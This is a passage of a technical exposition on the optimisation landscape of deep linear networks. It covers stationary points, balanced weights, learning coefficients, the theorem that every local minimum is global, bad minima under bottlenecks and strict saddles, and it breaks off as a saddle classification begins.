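$$W_L=\begin{pmatrix}U_S&U_QZ_L\end{pmatrix}D_{L-1}^{-1},\qquad
W_h=D_h\begin{pmatrix}I_r&0\\0&Z_h\end{pmatrix}D_{h-1}^{-1},\qquad
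W_1=D_1\begin{pmatrix}U_S^\top\hat W\\Z_1\end{pmatrix},$$

for $h=2,\dots,L-1$. In the right hidden bases, the first $r$ coordinates of every hidden layer carry the kept modes through unchanged. The remaining coordinates carry the blocks $Z_h$, whose sizes are whatever is left over.

Under the data assumptions of the previous section (distinct eigenvalues and $\Sigma_{XY}$ of full rank), every stationary point has this form. Weights of this form are not always stationary, but they are if $r$ equals the bottleneck width or if at least two of the blocks $Z_1,\dots,Z_L$ are zero. So at maximum rank the formula gives all the stationary points and nothing else, with the $D_h$ and $Z_h$ free. It gives every global minimum when $S$ contains as many of the strongest modes as the bottleneck allows.

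The blocks are harmless at maximum rank because some layer, possibly the input or output, has exactly $r$ units. That layer has no spare coordinates, so nothing that the blocks carry can get past it. In the running example no layer has any to spare, and the global minima are exactly

$$(W_1,W_2,W_3)=(D_1T,\;D_2D_1^{-1},\;D_2^{-1}).$$

Achour and colleagues believe they are the first to list all global minima explicitly. Yun and colleagues had earlier given a test that identifies global minima but does not construct them. Under this test, a stationary point is a global minimum if its map has maximum rank and the layers after the narrowest one produce outputs in the span of the strongest modes.

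### What the formula leaves open

Below maximum rank, we can find the exact condition by substituting the formula into the gradient equations. Let $R=\Sigma_{XY}U_Q$, which measures how the inputs correlate with the output directions that the network misses. The terms with $U_S$ drop out, because $U_Q^\top\Sigma U_S=0$, and what remains is one equation per layer:

$$Z_{h-1}\cdots Z_1\,R\,Z_L\cdots Z_{h+1}=0,\qquad h=1,\dots,L.$$

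Each equation multiplies all but one of the blocks in a cycle. If two blocks are zero, every equation contains at least one of them, so Achour and colleagues' condition is sufficient. But the products can also be zero when no block is zero.

The blocks form a network from the inputs to the missed output directions, and the equations hold exactly when this network is at a stationary point and computes the zero map. So we could list all stationary points if we could list those that compute the zero map.

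With two layers, the equations become $RZ_2=0$ and $Z_1R=0$, which are easy to solve. Since $R$ has full column rank, the first gives $Z_2=0$, and the second is linear in $Z_1$. In a two-layer version of the running example, the origin is the only stationary point whose overall map is zero.

With three layers and the zero map, the formula puts no restriction on the layers, and the cyclic equations reduce to

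$$W_3W_2=0,\qquad W_2W_1=0,\qquad W_1TW_3=0 .$$

One solution is

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

None of these layers is zero in any basis, so the sufficient condition does not cover this point. The necessary form also includes weights that are not stationary, such as $(I,0,I)$, whose gradient with respect to $W_2$ is $-2T$.

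The difference between the two conditions is significant here, though Wendin and Altafini call it slight. When two layers are zero, the third is free, which gives three families of dimension 4. The solutions missed by requiring two zero layers have three layers of rank one, each of which sends its outputs into directions that the next one maps to zero (counting $T$ as part of the cycle). We can choose three such directions and three strengths, so this family has dimension 6. Wendin and Altafini's list of saddle points has this requirement, so it leaves out the largest family.

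The recursive equations in *Critical Points of Neural Networks* have no such gap, and they need no assumptions on the data. They treat the output of the first $k$ layers as the input of a two-layer network, whose first layer is $W_{k+1}$ and whose second is the product of all later layers. The two-layer theorem gives both up to free matrices, and the procedure repeats for the next $k$. The difficulty is that the steps overlap. For example, one step gives the product $W_3W_2$, and a later step gives $W_3$ and $W_2$ separately, so the free matrices have to be chosen to make the results agree. The paper states this as a side condition without solving it.

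The layers have explicit solutions at maximum rank and at depth two. For deeper networks below maximum rank, the equations are exact, but nobody has solved them in general. Lejay and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Two rank-one points with the same map

Consider the stationary map $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ of the running example, which has loss 1 and $E=\mathrm{diag}(0,-1)$. Two ways of factorising it will be useful later:

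$$\text{A:}\quad W_1=W_2=W_3=\begin{pmatrix}2^{1/3}&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\qquad
\text{B:}\quad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\; W_2=I,\; W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

All the matrices are diagonal, so we can check the gradients entry by entry:

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| $(W_3W_2)^\top E$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2^{2/3},0)\,\mathrm{diag}(0,-1)=0$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)\,\mathrm{diag}(0,-1)=0$ |
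| $W_3^\top E\,W_1^\top$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2^{1/3}\cdot0\cdot2^{1/3},\;0\cdot(-1)\cdot0)=0$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1\cdot0\cdot2,\;0\cdot(-1)\cdot0)=0$ |
| $E\,(W_2W_1)^\top$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0,-1)\,\mathrm{diag}(2^{2/3},0)=0$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0,-1)\,\mathrm{diag}(2,0)=0$ |

At point B, the parameterisation has $D_1=D_2=I$, $Z_1=0$, $Z_2=1$ and $Z_3=0$. At point A, all three blocks are zero, and the bases are $D_1=\mathrm{diag}(2^{-2/3},1)$ and $D_2=\mathrm{diag}(2^{-1/3},1)$.

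The cyclic equations also tell us what other factorisations of this map are stationary. The blocks $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are single numbers, and $Z_1=(a,b)$ is a row. Since $R=(0,1)^\top$, the equations say that

$$Z_3Z_2=0,\qquad bZ_3=0,\qquad Z_2b=0 ,$$

so at most one of $b$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ is nonzero. A change of basis removes $a$ and scales the nonzero number to 1. Up to changes of basis there are therefore four stationary factorisations: one where all layers have rank 1, like A, and three where a single layer has rank 2. At point B this is the middle layer. The ranks of the layers decide whether the loss curves downward somewhere, which it does at B but not at A.

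### Balanced weights

Weights are balanced if neighbouring layers satisfy

$$W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}=W_lW_l^\top,\qquad l=1,\dots,L-1 .$$

At point A both sides are $\mathrm{diag}(2^{2/3},0)$ for every pair of layers. At point B we have $W_2^\top W_2=I$ but $W_1W_1^\top=\mathrm{diag}(4,0)$.

Balance matters because the singular value decomposition of a product usually has little to do with those of its factors. Write $W_l=U_l\Lambda_lV_l^\top$. Then

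$$W_2W_1=U_2\Lambda_2\,(V_2^\top U_1)\,\Lambda_1V_1^\top ,$$

and the matrix $V_2^\top U_1$ in the middle mixes the modes. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$ have the same singular values, 2 and ½. Multiplying the former by itself gives singular values 4 and ¼, while multiplying it by the latter gives the identity. If we put a rotation by 45 degrees between two copies of $\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$, the singular values are about 2.99 and 0.33. So knowing the singular values of every layer is not enough to know those of the network.

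If the weights are balanced, the decompositions fit together. The condition reads

$$V_{l+1}\Lambda_{l+1}^\top\Lambda_{l+1}V_{l+1}^\top=U_l\Lambda_l\Lambda_l^\top U_l^\top .$$

These are two eigendecompositions of one matrix, so neighbouring layers have the same nonzero singular values, and we may choose $V_{l+1}=U_l$. The $U$ and $V$ matrices between layers then cancel in the product. The singular values of the product are the $L$-th powers of those of each layer, so a mode of strength $s$ in the product has strength $s^{1/L}$ in every layer. For point A this is $2^{1/3}$.

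Balance is sufficient but not necessary for this cancellation. Point B is not balanced, but its layers' decompositions still line up because all the layers are diagonal. Wendin and Altafini call such aligned weights decoupled and treat them as a separate special case. In decoupled weights, a mode's strength can differ from layer to layer, whereas in balanced weights it must be the same in every layer.

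With whitened inputs, balance closes the gap left in the previous subsections. Let $s_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the strengths and directions of the target's modes. Every balanced stationary point has the form

$$W_l=\sum_{i\in S}s_i^{1/L}\,q_i^{(l)}\,q_i^{(l-1)\top},\qquad q_i^{(0)}=v_i,\quad q_i^{(L)}=u_i ,$$

where the vectors $q_i^{(l)}$ in each hidden layer are any $r$ orthonormal vectors. Conversely, all these points are stationary, because the layers never touch the directions in which $E$ is nonzero. Arbitrary invertible matrices no longer appear, and only rotations and reflections of the hidden layers are left.

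Menon (2024), in *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network*, counts the dimensions. For $L$ square layers of width $d$ and full rank, the balanced weights form a smooth set of dimension

$$d^2+(L-1)\frac{d(d-1)}{2}.$$

The $d^2$ term comes from the end-to-end map, and the rest comes from one rotation per hidden layer. In the running example, this gives $4+2=6$ dimensions out of 12. The balanced global minima have only two dimensions, one for each rotation angle, while the full set of global minima has eight.

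Training puts weights on this set only if they start there, since gradient flow conserves the differences $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top$.

### The shape of the set of factorisations

*Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) determines how large the set of all weights with a given product is, using the theory of quivers, which studies chains of vector spaces joined by linear maps. It starts by classifying the weights by rank. Two settings of the weights differ only by changes of basis, now including the input and output bases, exactly when every partial product $W_b\cdots W_a$ has the same rank in both. Only finitely many patterns of ranks are possible. For two 2×2 layers there are ten, and in six of them the product is zero.

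If two $2\times 2$ layers satisfy $W_2W_1=0$, then either $W_1=0$ and $W_2$ is free, or $W_2=0$ and $W_1$ is free, or both have rank 1 and $W_2$ maps the image of $W_1$ to zero. The first two pieces have dimension 4 and the third has dimension 5. Their closures intersect, for instance at the origin.

For larger networks the number of pieces grows quickly. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi find the codimension of the set (the number of weights minus the dimension of its largest pieces) and the number of those pieces. A target $B$ of rank $r$ splits the problem in two. The codimension is

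$$\operatorname{codim}=c_0+r(d_0+d_L-r),$$

where $c_0$ is the codimension of the settings with product zero in a network whose layers are all narrower by $r$. If $r$ is the bottleneck width, then $c_0=0$, and the set of factorisations is a single smooth piece in the algebraic sense. Over the real numbers it may still fall apart. The global minima of the running example form four disconnected parts, because the determinants of the three layers must multiply to 2 and an even number of them can be negative.

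Finding $c_0$, the codimension of the set of weights whose product is zero, means minimising a quadratic function over whole numbers, and this problem has an explicit solution. When all widths equal $d$, $c_0 = d(d+1)/2$ for any number of layers greater than $d$. Surprisingly, $c_0$ does not depend on the order of the widths. For example, networks with widths 2–2–3 and 2–3–2 have 10 and 12 weights respectively, but $c_0 = 4$ for both.

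For the running example we can set these results beside the stationary points found above:

| Map | Dimension of all factorisations | Dimension of the stationary ones |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 9 | 6 |
| $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ | 8 | 7 |
| $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ | 8 | 7 |
| $T$ | 8 | 8 |

The dimension of 7 for $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ comes from points like B, where $W_1$ has one free column, $W_3$ has one free row, and $W_2$ is any invertible matrix. One equation sets the product's nonzero entry to 2, so the count is $2+2+4-1$. The other two families with a layer of rank 2 also have dimension 7. All three families meet at the points where every layer has rank 1, which form a set of dimension 6 that includes point A.

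These counts contradict a bound in Wendin and Altafini, who state that the stationary points at each loss value form a set of dimension at least $d_1^2+\dots+d_{L-1}^2$, which is 8 here, because a change of the hidden bases has that many free parameters. But different changes of basis can give the same weights, and at the origin they all do. The bound holds for the minima of the running example. With three units in each hidden layer, it fails even for the minima, which have dimension 17 while the bound is 18.

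### The learning coefficient

The size of this set determines how much of the weight space lies close to a perfect fit. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, consider the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume behaves like

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

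and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. At an ordinary minimum, where the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the region has a width proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in each direction, so $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. A smaller $\lambda$ means a more degenerate minimum, with more room around it.

The running example has 12 weights. The loss is constant along eight directions and rises quadratically along the other four, so $\lambda=4/2=2$. An ordinary minimum, where the loss rises quadratically in all 12 directions, would have $\lambda=6$.

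In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the learning coefficient $\lambda$. For example, $x^4$ has a single minimum on a line, so half the codimension is ½, but the region where $x^4\le\varepsilon$ has a width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda$ is ¼. For deep linear networks, $\lambda$ is always exactly half the codimension, although similar flat spots might have been expected where the pieces of the solution set cross. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found this by comparing their formula for the codimension with the complicated exact formula for $\lambda$ that Aoyagi derived in 2024. They call the networks "mildly singular".

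The two-weight network shows how mild the effect of a crossing is. If its target is 0, the loss $(vw)^2$ is zero on both axes. In the square where $|v|$ and $|w|$ are at most 1, the region with loss at most $\varepsilon$ has area

$$4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The exponent is ½, as for a single line, and the crossing adds only the logarithm. For the running example with target 0, the codimension is 3 and $\lambda=\tfrac32$, and adding more layers of width 2 changes neither value. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove the equality for the smallest coefficient on the solution set. They expect it to hold at each point but leave the proof to later work.

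In singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with degenerate minima, $\lambda$ determines to leading order where a Bayesian learner's probability over weights concentrates when there is a lot of data. Algebraic geometers call $\lambda$ the log canonical threshold. It is hard to compute for learning models, partly because, as *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) notes, the singular points are not isolated.

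For most neural networks, researchers can only estimate $\lambda$, by drawing random samples of weights near a trained solution. Deep linear networks let them check such estimates against exact values. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five sampling algorithms on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. The most accurate was a version of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise) that adapts its step size to each weight. No existing theorem guarantees that it works, because the convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the weights. The loss of a deep linear network with $L$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2L$, so the gradient grows faster than that when $L \geq 2$.

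## Checking that every local minimum is global

The stationary points of the running example have losses 5, 4, 1 and 0. With the squared loss, every local minimum of a deep linear network is a global minimum, so the points with losses 5, 4 and 1 are not local minima where gradient descent could settle permanently.

### Versions of the theorem

Baldi and Hornik proved the theorem for two layers in 1989 and conjectured it for more. Kawaguchi proved the conjecture in 2016 and showed that every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a saddle point.

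Later proofs needed weaker assumptions. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, allowed repeated eigenvalues. Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018), in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks*, assumed nothing about the desired outputs, but their proof covers only two layers. Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, replaced the squared loss with any convex differentiable loss, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification, but had to exclude hidden layers narrower than both the input and the output. Lejay and colleagues cover the squared loss at any depth and width.

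| Proof | Layers | Widths | Data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | 2 | hidden layer narrower than $d_0=d_2$ | $\Sigma_{XX}$, $\Sigma_{XY}$ invertible, eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ distinct | squared |
| Kawaguchi | any | $d_L\le d_0$ | $\Sigma_{XX}$, $\Sigma_{XY}$ of full rank, eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ distinct | squared |
| Lu and Kawaguchi | any | any | $\Sigma_{XX}$, $\Sigma_{YY}$ invertible | squared |
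| Zhu and colleagues | 2 | any | $\Sigma_{XX}$ invertible | squared |
| Laurent and von Brecht | any | no hidden layer narrower than both input and output | any | convex, differentiable |
| Lejay and colleagues | any | any | $\Sigma_{XX}$ invertible | squared |

The result also holds without the condition that the inputs have full rank. As noted earlier, discarding the redundant part of the data leaves a smaller problem whose inputs have full rank. Every small change to that problem's first layer comes from a small change to $W_1$, so a local minimum of the original loss gives a local minimum of the smaller problem, where the theorem applies.

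### The proof

The proof by Laurent and von Brecht is short and needs little beyond the singular value decomposition. Write the loss as a function $f(W)$ of the end-to-end map, and let $G$ be the gradient of $f$ at $W$. For the squared loss $G=2E$. The gradient equations keep their form:

$$W_{L:l+1}^\top\,G\,W_{l-1:1}^\top=0,\qquad l=1,\dots,L.$$

Since $f$ is convex, a point with $G=0$ is a global minimum, so we have to show that $G=0$ at every local minimum. Suppose that no layer is narrower than the input. (If the output is narrower than the input, transpose all the matrices and reverse their order.)

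The easy case is when $W_{L-1:1}$, the part of the network before the last layer, sends no nonzero input to zero. Changing only the last layer can then move $W$ in any direction, and the last equation, $G\,W_{L-1:1}^\top=0$, implies $G=0$.

Otherwise, let $k$ be the first layer for which $W_{k:1}$ sends some nonzero input to zero. From there on, the signals arriving at layer $j$ fill fewer than $d_0$ dimensions, while the layer has at least $d_0$ units. So for each $j$ from $k$ to $L-1$ there is a unit vector $u_j$ perpendicular to everything that arrives at layer $j$. Now replace

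$$W_{j+1}\quad\text{by}\quad \tilde W_{j+1}=W_{j+1}+\delta_j\,w_ju_j^\top ,$$

with small numbers $\delta_j$ and arbitrary vectors $w_j$. The added terms multiply signals that are zero, so the end-to-end map and the loss stay the same.

If a point is close enough to a local minimum and has the same loss, it is a local minimum too. All the gradients therefore vanish at the new points as well. In the equation for layer $k$ we can cancel the factor $W_{k-1:1}^\top$, because $W_{k-1:1}$ sends no nonzero input to zero. This leaves

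$$(\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_{k+1})^\top G=0$$

for every choice of the $\delta_j$ and $w_j$. Subtract the equation with $\delta_k=0$ from the one with $\delta_k>0$. The difference is $\delta_k\,u_kw_k^\top(\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_{k+2})^\top G=0$, and since $w_k$ is arbitrary, $(\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_{k+2})^\top G=0$. Each repetition removes one more layer, until $G=0$ remains.

We apply this to point A of the running example, where every layer is $\mathrm{diag}(2^{1/3},0)$ and the loss is 1. The first layer maps the second input to zero, so $k=1$. We put a small $\delta$ in the lower right corner of $W_2$ and of $W_3$. The product is still $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, but the gradient with respect to $W_1$ is now $\mathrm{diag}(0,-2\delta^2)$. Raising the lower right entry of $W_1$ from 0 to a small $t>0$ lowers the loss to $(1-\delta^2t)^2$. Since $\delta$ and $t$ can be arbitrarily small,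 point A is not a local minimum.

Suppose the narrowest hidden layer has width $r$, smaller than the widths of both the input and output layers. Changing the layers then cannot move $W$ in every direction. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, prove that a similar perturbation still works whenever $W$ has rank below $r$, so at a local minimum either $G=0$ or $W$ has rank $r$. Lu and Kawaguchi show that if $W$ has rank $r$, small changes of the layers produce every nearby matrix of rank at most $r$. In that case, $W$ is a local minimum of $f$ among these matrices.

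The rest of the argument needs the squared loss. The stationary maps of rank $r$ are those that keep $r$ modes. Suppose such a map keeps mode $j$ but drops a stronger mode $i$. Turning the output direction $u_j$ towards $u_i$ by an angle $\varphi$ changes the loss by $-(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)\sin^2\varphi$. This is negative for arbitrarily small $\varphi \neq 0$, so the map is not a local minimum. Only the maps that keep the $r$ strongest modes can be local minima, and these are the global minima.

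Trager and colleagues also count the independent directions of downward curvature among the matrices of rank $r$. There is one for each pair of a kept mode and a stronger dropped mode. Saddle points with a lower loss do not always have fewer of these directions, contrary to Baldi's claim in *Linear Learning* that they have fewer and are therefore harder to leave. For example, suppose $\lambda=100,4,3,2,1$, the bottleneck has width 2, and a linear map fits the data perfectly. Keeping the first and fifth modes gives a loss of 9 and three such directions, but keeping the second and third gives a loss of 103 and only two.

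### Testing a given stationary point

The theorem leaves two possibilities for a stationary point, and the test mentioned earlier, from *Global optimality conditions for deep neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2017), decides between them. The point is a global minimum exactly when $W$ has the largest possible rank and, if some hidden layer is narrower than both ends, the layers after the narrowest one produce outputs in the span of the strongest modes. No efficient test of this kind is known for non-convex functions in general.

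The four stationary maps of the running example have ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2, so only $T$, which has rank 2, passes. With a hidden layer of width 1, both $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ have the largest possible rank, but only $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ passes because the leading eigenvector is $(1,0)$.

The test assumes that $\Sigma_{YX}$ has full rank. With the target $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and no bottleneck, the global minimum has rank 1, so the test wrongly rejects it. Without a bottleneck, computing $E$ is simpler, since it is zero at the global minima and at no other stationary point.

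Rounding is another difficulty, since a numerical search never reaches a gradient of exactly zero. Set all three layers of the running example to $0.01\,I$. The product, $10^{-6}I$, has full rank, and the gradient of each layer has a norm below 0.0005, but the loss is still almost 5. The proof by Yun and colleagues contains an inequality that deals with this. If no layer is narrower than the output, then

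$$\lVert\nabla_{W_1}\mathcal L\rVert\;\ge\;2\,\sigma_{\min}(W_{L:2})\,\lVert E\rVert ,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. With whitened inputs and no bottleneck, the loss exceeds its minimum by $\lVert E\rVert^2$, so it is at most $\bigl(\lVert\nabla_{W_1}\mathcal L\rVert/2\sigma_{\min}\bigr)^2$ too high. For the layers $0.01\,I$ we have $\sigma_{\min}=10^{-4}$, and the bound is about 5, so the small gradient is no evidence of a good fit.

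Yun and colleagues also apply their test to linear residual networks, whose layers have the form $I+A_l$. If all singular values of every $A_l$ are below 1, every layer is invertible, so $W$ has full rank and every stationary point in this region is a global minimum. Hardt and Ma had proved this earlier for targets with a positive determinant. Yun and colleagues drop that condition, but this adds nothing, because the determinant of $W$ is always positive in this region and a target with a negative determinant therefore has no stationary points there.

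### Pure and spurious critical points

A gradient can vanish because of the set of maps that the network can represent, or because of how the layers parameterise that set. Trager and colleagues call a critical point pure if its map $W$ is a critical point of $f$ on the set of representable maps, and spurious otherwise. "Spurious" means something different in "spurious local minimum", so we call a local minimum above the global minimum a bad minimum instead.

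In the running example, every 2×2 matrix is representable and the only critical point of $f$ is $T$. So the global minima are pure, and the stationary points that compute $0$, $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ are spurious. If we narrow a hidden layer to width 1, only matrices of rank at most 1 are representable. The matrices $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ are critical points of $f$ restricted to this set, so the stationary points that compute them are now pure. The stationary points that compute $0$ are still spurious, because the definition only admits smooth points of the set, and this set is a cone that is not smooth at its tip, $0$.

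Every factorisation of the same map is stationary if the critical point is pure, while some are not stationary if it is spurious. For the zero map, $(0,I,I)$ is an example of a factorisation that is not stationary.

For a convex differentiable loss, every bad minimum is pure, so we can look for one by studying $f$ on the matrices of rank at most $r$, whatever the network's depth. If there is no bottleneck, these are all the matrices, and a convex function on them has no bad minima. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) states that if a deep linear network has a bad minimum, so does a two-layer one.

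### A bad minimum behind a bottleneck

With a bottleneck, a small change to the squared loss can create a bad minimum. Take the target $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, whitened inputs and a single hidden unit, and let errors in the off-diagonal entries count $b$ times:

$$f(W)=(w_{11}-2)^2+(w_{22}-1)^2+b\,(w_{12}^2+w_{21}^2).$$

This function is smooth and convex, and for $b=1$ it is the squared loss. Every rank-one matrix near $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ has the form

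$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha\beta/(1+c)&\alpha\\ \beta&1+c\end{pmatrix}$$

with small $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$. To second order, its loss is

$$4+c^2+b(\alpha^2+\beta^2)-4\alpha\beta\;\ge\;4+c^2+(b-2)(\alpha^2+\beta^2).$$

For $b>2$ the loss rises in every direction from $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, so this matrix is a local minimum. It is not global, because its loss is 4 and $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ has loss 1. The weights $W_1=(0\;\;1)$ and $W_2=(0\;\;1)^\top$ have product $W_2W_1=\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. Since nearby weights have nearby products, these weights are also a local minimum of the network's loss that is not global.

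Setting $\alpha=\beta=t$ and $c=0$ turns the map towards the stronger mode, and the loss becomes $4+(2b-4)t^2+t^4$. The turn reduces the error in the upper left entry but creates errors off the diagonal. For small $t$, the reduction is larger than the new errors at $b=1$, so the loss falls, but smaller at $b=3$, so the loss rises.

We can also work out how high the barrier is. If the diagonal entries are $a$ and $d$, both non-negative, the cheapest off-diagonal entries are both $\sqrt{ad}$, and the loss is

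$$(a-2)^2+(d-1)^2+2b\,ad .$$

For $b=3$ this has a saddle point at $a=\tfrac18$, $d=\tfrac58$ with loss 4.125, and the loss reaches at least that value on every path from $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$. As $b$ grows, the barrier rises towards 5, the loss of the zero map. A second hidden unit removes the barrier, since the upper left entry can then grow without creating any other error.

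This problem can arise when the loss weights individual entries separately, as here, where the first output's error gets more weight on one example and the second output's on the other. Weighting whole examples or whole outputs does not cause it, because that amounts to multiplying $W$ by an invertible matrix on one side, which preserves rank and leads back to the squared loss.

Trager and colleagues tested how common such minima are. They drew 2,000 random pairs of a target and a quadratic loss on 3×3 matrices and searched numerically for the critical points of each loss on the rank-one matrices. For almost every target, the ordinary squared loss has three critical points on these matrices, one of which is a local minimum. Of the random losses, 597 had one local minimum and the other 1,403 had two to four. They compare the squared loss to a circle and the others to ellipses. From almost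 any point in the plane, the distance to a circle has two critical points, while the distance to an ellipse has two or four, depending on the point's position.

### Kinks, saddles and missing connections

Without a bottleneck, the theorem still needs a differentiable loss. Laurent and von Brecht give a counterexample with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs $(x,y)$:

$$f(x,y)=|x|+\max(1-y,0)-1 .$$

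The lowest value is $-1$, at $x=0$ and any $y\ge1$. At $W_1=0$ and $W_2=(1\;\;0)^\top$, the loss is 0. Small changes to these weights produce only outputs with $|y|\le|x|/2$, for which the loss is $|x|-y\ge|x|/2$. So this point is a local minimum but not a global one. The proof fails because $f$ has a kink at zero, so no single gradient $G$ works at all nearby points.

The loss must also be convex. With $f(x,y)=x^2-y^2$, the same weights are again a local minimum, although $f$ has a saddle at zero and no minimum.

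The theorem covers only fully connected layers. *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2021) describes it as apparently still open whether linear networks with missing connections can have bad minima under the squared loss, a question that dates from 1989. Weight decay can create bad minima even in fully connected networks.

### No guarantee of convergence

Kawaguchi concluded from the absence of bad minima that deep linear networks should be tractable to train with gradient methods. The theorem alone does not establish this, because it describes the shape of the loss and not the path of an algorithm. Gradient descent started at the origin of the running example never moves. For the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(1-vw)^2$, gradient flow from any point with $v=-w$ preserves this relation and shrinks both weights toward zero, so it converges to the saddle point at the origin.

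Such starting points are rare in the two-weight case, where they fill only a line. To prove that they are rare in general, we also need to know about the saddle points. Zhu and colleagues explain that if every local minimum is global and every saddle point is strict, gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum with probability one. Two-layer networks meet both conditions, but Kawaguchi showed that deeper ones have non-strict saddles.

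A guarantee that every local minimum is global gives no convergence rate. The two-weight loss has high curvature at the global minimum $(10,\,0.1)$, so gradient descent is stable there only with steps below about 0.02, compared with steps up to 1 at $(1,1)$. Kawaguchi noted that such poor conditioning can slow training even without bad minima.

The theorem does not guarantee that a minimum exists either. With one weight per layer, the classification loss $\log(1+e^{-W})$ falls towards zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. The network has no local minima, so the theorem holds trivially.

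Lejay and colleagues prove that a path of decreasing loss leads from every saddle point to a global minimum. Gradient descent need not follow this path, and they list how long it takes to escape from near a saddle point as an open question.

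## Testing whether a saddle point has a downhill curvature

Gradient descent usually leaves a strict saddle point quickly, because the loss curves downward in some direction. Near a non-strict saddle point, training can stall for so long that it looks finished. Both kinds occur in deep linear networks, sometimes with the same end-to-end map and the same loss. Achour and colleagues found a way to tell them apart from the ranks of a few matrix products, without computing the Hessian.

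### Why strict saddle points rarely trap gradient descent

Near a stationary point with Hessian $H$, a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from that point by roughly $I-\eta H$. If $H$ has an eigenvalue $-c$ with $c>0$, the component of the displacement along the corresponding eigenvector grows by a factor of $1+\eta c$ at every step. In this approximation, gradient descent can converge to the saddle only if the initial displacement has no component along that eigenvector, which is true for almost no starting point.

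In 2016 Lee and colleagues proved this for functions with isolated saddle points and a gradient that changes at a bounded rate. Deep linear networks meet neither condition, because their saddle points come in continuous families and their gradients are polynomials of degree $2L-1$. In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2025) assume only that the function has two continuous derivatives. They prove that for almost every constant step size, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle have measure zero. They also give a counterexample that shows why some step sizes must be excluded. The function has a strict saddle at the origin and equals $\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$ outside a disc of radius 2, so a step of size exactly 1 takes every point outside the disc straight to the saddle.

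The theorem does not cover non-strict saddles. The function $x^3$ has one at 0, and gradient descent with a small step size converges to it from every small positive $x$. The theorem also does not bound how long it takes to escape a strict saddle. As Musat and Boumal recount, gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to escape certain regions near a strict saddle, while adding random noise reduces this to polynomially many.

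### Where a negative curvature can come from

Change every layer $W_l$ by $tV_l$ and expand the loss in powers of $t$. At a stationary point the first-order term is zero, and the coefficient of $t^2$ is

$$c_2=\Bigl\lVert\sum_i W_{L:i+1}V_iW_{i-1:1}X\Bigr\rVert^2+2\sum_{i>j}\bigl\langle W_{L:i+1}V_i\,W_{i-1:j+1}\,V_jW_{j-1:1},\;E\bigr\rangle .$$

The saddle is strict exactly when some choice of the $V_l$ makes $c_2$ negative. The squared norm cannot do this, so the decrease has to come from the sum on the right, where each term changes two layers at once. We can write the inner product for one pair as a trace:

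$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(V_i\;\cdot\;W_{i-1:j+1}\;\cdot\;V_j\;\cdot\;W_{j-1:1}E^\top W_{L:i+1}\bigr).$$

The error matrix now connects the last layer to the first, so the layers form a cycle. A matrix product separates the two changed layers on each side of the cycle, and if either product is zero, the pair contributes nothing.

Achour and colleagues put $\Sigma_{XY}$ in the place of $E^\top$ and call the two products the complementary blocks of the pair $(i,j)$:

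$$W_{i-1:j+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{j-1:1}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,W_{L:i+1}.$$

For neighbouring layers, the left block is the identity. If the end-to-end map has rank $r$, both blocks have rank at least $r$ because the kept modes pass through them. A block of rank exactly $r$ cannot also carry a missing mode. A pair is tightened if at least one of its blocks has rank $r$, and a stationary point is tightened if all its pairs are.

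### The classification

The classification relies on the same data assumptions as the formula for the layers. Let $S$ be the set of modes that the map keeps. The procedure has three steps.

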